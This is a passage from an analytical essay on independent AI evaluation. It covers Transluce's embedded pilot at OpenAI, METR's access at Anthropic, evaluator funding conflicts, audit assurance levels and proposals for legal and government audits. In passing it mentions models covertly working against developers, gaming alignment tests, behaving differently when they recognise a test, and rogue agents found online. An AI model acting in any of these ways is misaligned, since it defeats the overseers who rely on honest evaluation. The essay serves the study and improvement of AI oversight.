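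Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the Committee directly. This comes fairly close to the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with the board, and OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad finding from the people who oversee them. Transluce doesn't control what the Committee does with the findings.

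Transluce's announcement includes no protection against retaliation and no funding arrangement of the kind the letter describes. These omissions matter more because OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second, which can create some pressure even if OpenAI makes no threats.

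Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard mainly for disclosure. It says its final report will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Companies and evaluators currently describe their arrangements in whatever terms they like, so using the standard should make the pilot easier to compare with other evaluations.

### Is this a first step or a retreat?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Transluce as one of four participating organisations, alongside Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. Using several evaluators with different skills meets one of the letter's conditions, at least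 on paper. Goodfire fits less well, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI chose to run them and the partners are credible. But he says the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention the pledge, so he suspects that the company is backing away from its stronger promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

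Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because "they tell you what you're missing." None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

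Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee worried about safety would probably hesitate to speak to an evaluator on those terms.

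Apollo's published terms on redactions, however, are better than Transluce's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's announcement mentions no such limit.

In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce likewise calls its pilot a first step and says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

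Starting small is reasonable. Neither side has much experience of this, and evaluators who spend six weeks reading chains of thought and internal tests could find flaws that outsiders without that access would have missed. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker. No settled standard existed, but the Forum had listed its conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted more of them.

OpenAI could also use the pilot to claim more outside scrutiny than it has accepted. Transluce has reduced that risk by publishing the terms in advance and stating that they are not employee-like. Whether the critics are right to call this a retreat will depend largely on the 2027 assessment, especially on whether OpenAI drops the ban on publishing results about internal models.

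### How METR's access at Anthropic compares

Anthropic has gone further and started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian technology site that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, which is nearly the opposite of Apollo's approved list at OpenAI.

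Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much closer to the Forum's letter than Transluce's terms are, and they improve on METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether, although it did not redact anything.

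METR's next report shows how much redaction can still matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

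METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR had begun the work before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

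Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's written risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR's later team saw far more, but readers could not see most of the best evidence. Deeper access tends to have this effect because the most revealing evidence about a company is often what its competitors most want. Transluce should expect the same problem at OpenAI.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trustworthy evaluator's conclusion is a poor substitute for the evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has learned to game them. Experts therefore need to see and debate the evidence before anyone can develop good standards. Transluce's founders started from the same premise when they argued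 that auditing methods should be public. By that reasoning, Transluce's pilot will be most useful if Transluce can publish what is wrong with OpenAI's tests in enough detail for other researchers to build better ones.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors in the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The objection applies at least as strongly to Transluce, whose access ends after six weeks and whose next assessment depends on terms OpenAI has not yet agreed to.

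## Are evaluators like Transluce independent enough, and who else could do the work?

According to Transluce's independence policy, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves paid Transluce nothing that year. Even so, the donors work for two companies Transluce examines, and its founders object to companies judging their own models.

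### Safeguards on the money

Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and as an organisation it holds no equity in AI developers. When it publishes an evaluation, it discloses whether the developer, the developer's close competitors or the employees of either have funded Transluce. It will also disclose if anyone paid for the evaluation, though it hasn't done any paid evaluations so far. Staff, board members and supervised contractors must report possible conflicts of interest. People who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in it can't evaluate its systems.

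These rules deal well with a donor who wants to dictate a result or a researcher who owns shares, but they do much less about Transluce's dependence on its income. Recusal replaces a conflicted person with someone who has no conflict, but everyone at Transluce is paid from the same budget. A donor could influence the work without asking for anything, because Transluce's managers know where a third of the money came from.

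The donors may well want harsh reports, since people who fund a watchdog over their own employer are presumably worried about what the company is building. But many of them probably also hold shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them money.

The 38% total may also understate Transluce's ties to the industry. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked at a developer when they gave, so the total would exclude outside investors and someone who left Anthropic in May with a large shareholding and donated in June. Transluce's policy also commits it to publishing the proportion of such money but not the number of donors. Transluce is more likely to face a sudden shortfall if the money comes from one large donor than if it comes from thirty small ones, who are unlikely to all stop giving at once.

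The recusal rule has another gap. At a minimum, it keeps people from evaluating a company in which they have a stake, but not from evaluating that company's rivals. Transluce could close most of these gaps with little effort by counting donors with large stakes in AI companies, publishing the share of its donations that came from its biggest donor, and extending recusal to rivals.

In its fundraising appeal, Transluce argues that donations let it build its tools openly and put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. The argument has some merit, because an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has to win the next contract, while a donor who has made an unrestricted gift has less influence, at least until the next appeal. But the argument is strongest when the donors come from outside the industry, and in 2025 many of Transluce's did not. Transluce also cites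 praise from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Their praise is good evidence that the work is technically strong, but not that Transluce is independent.

Earned revenue made up about 20% of Transluce's funding at the time of the appeal, and Transluce hoped to grow it into a sustainable business. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Docent, though neither can have paid for it in 2025, when Transluce had no revenue from developers. Both would be obvious customers for a commercial version, and selling to them could create a new conflict of interest. Transluce's policy allows such sales, but the AI Evaluator Forum letter that both founders signed rules out other significant business between embedded evaluators and the companies they examine.

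### Ties between evaluators and companies

The complaint about donors is part of a wider one about the field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the connections among the Forum's members and finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about similar arrangements if the companies were BP and Shell.

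Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would probably trust Transluce a little less because of the 32%. But its published findings don't obviously favour Anthropic. In the mental health study, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4 did about as badly as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

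Bias in what Transluce chooses to investigate would be harder to spot. Its two main reports on rogue agents both pointed to OpenAI, with varying confidence. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's agents left the traces, but readers can't confirm that from the reports alone.

In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the Forum's AEF-1 standard. The standard's employment question covers only whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, could still answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

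One of Bak-Coleman's examples involves Transluce. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor on GPT-4o's system card, and later co-authored the mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. GPT-4o did badly in that report, so there is no sign that his earlier work softened the findings. Still, readers should not have to infer that from the results, and a one-line disclosure would have been easy to add.

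Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. They have a point, since a handful of companies hold much of the knowledge of how to train and test these models. A rule against ever hiring from those companies would produce independent evaluators who miss things. A waiting period before someone evaluates a former employer would be better.

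### Can anyone rely on the results?

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could still be wrong. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs such evaluations, has described the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

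The companies' promises of access don't solve this problem, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Access lets evaluators look at a model or a document, but what they see is evidence only if they have a sound reason to think it predicts how the model will behave elsewhere. METR's team at OpenAI had more material than people could read, and better access to GPT-4o would not have fixed the faulty test environment that lowered the model's hacking score.

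Transluce's open tools and published transcripts help with some of this. For example, anyone who suspects that donors influenced the scoring can redo it. Openness works better than a conflict of interest policy for errors of that kind, because readers do not have to trust the evaluator.

But openness can't show that simulated users resemble real ones, or that a model would behave the same way if it didn't recognise the test. Publishing transcripts may even make tests easier to recognise, if the transcripts end up in later models' training data. Openness also doesn't help readers notice questions that an evaluator never asked. And an evaluator can't be open about results when a contract prevents their publication, as OpenAI's does for results about internal-only models.

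### Formal audits with levels of assurance

If readers can't see the evidence, they at least need to know how thorough the examination was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system for this, modelled partly on industries where auditors review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against standards. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence its conclusions deserve:

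- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mostly assesses a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
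- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant. It is not feasible yet either.

On this scale, Transluce's pilot at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, because OpenAI selects much of the material and the review covers one group of tests. Such a label would help a reader who sees only the headline "independent assessment".

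The proposal is also stricter about independence than AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the firms auditing listed American companies.

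It is less clear who would pay. Companies normally pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Anthropic already uses a commercial firm, the consultancy Accenture, as one of its evaluators, though it says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Cotra objects more fundamentally that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that could be clearly confirmed or refuted. This is a serious weakness, since an assurance level describes how hard the auditor looked, and a thorough audit built on a bad test for deception would still give the wrong answer. Formal audits therefore make most sense now for questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether a company monitors all of its internal agents.

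### Audits required by law

In the United States, outside testing still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios noted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican congressmen Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, called it the most complete federal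 framework yet for such checks. OpenAI also supports the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The best reason to require outside audits by law is that a company could no longer end scrutiny after a bad report. That would help an evaluator in Transluce's position at OpenAI, where it will write one assessment while it still needs agreement on the next. But much would depend on who picks the auditor, because a developer that has to hire one but can choose which could still withhold work from an auditor whose findings it disliked.

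In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in *Accounting Today*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An auditor who arrives after an incident can examine only what the company kept.

The bill does not seem close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

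### Government evaluators

A government could do the testing itself. Its evaluators would not need donations from AI employees or fees from AI companies, and a legislature could give them the power to demand access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. Because the companies run the trials themselves, this works only if the regulator knows what a good trial looks like, and AI regulators don't yet know that about tests of AI models.

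The United States has a federal office for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill, also by Obernolte, that would establish the office in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The biggest drawback of government evaluators is their political dependence. An administration that wants faster AI development can underfund them or direct them to study other things. In September 2026 the White House preferred that the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds". Governments may also struggle to keep up with the technology, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors as well.

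### Companies testing one another

AI companies could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025. A rival has the expertise and computing power to find subtle problems, and no reason to judge the model too favorably. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs could test each other's models too.

A developer testing a competitor's model has a reason to exaggerate its problems, or to go easy in the hope of similar treatment. Some people also told Curi that competition between the top companies made this kind of testing unlikely to work. Developers would be especially reluctant to give competitors their unreleased models, though early testing matters most for those models.

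An industry standards body might ease that problem by acting as an intermediary between the rivals. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. But every company in the industry would save time and money if the tests were easier, and the founders' objection to companies judging their own safety applies almost as well to a group of companies as to one.

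### Where Transluce fits

Transluce's plans come closest to a mix of private evaluators and government. In its appeal, Transluce set aside 10% of the money for work that included setting standards, increasing the number of evaluators and giving governments technical analysis. It is also a contractor to the European Union's AI Office. Conrad Stosz, its head of governance, used to lead the federal testing centre and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, although his co-authorship does not commit Transluce to the paper's proposals.

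Auditors and governments would need better tests, and Transluce is well placed to develop them in public. It can also investigate without a client's request, as it did with the agents on the public internet.

If companies, auditors and regulators all use Docent to read their transcripts, however, they could all overlook a behaviour that Docent tends to miss, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Evaluators can guard against this by reading some transcripts themselves and checking important results with software that Transluce did not build.
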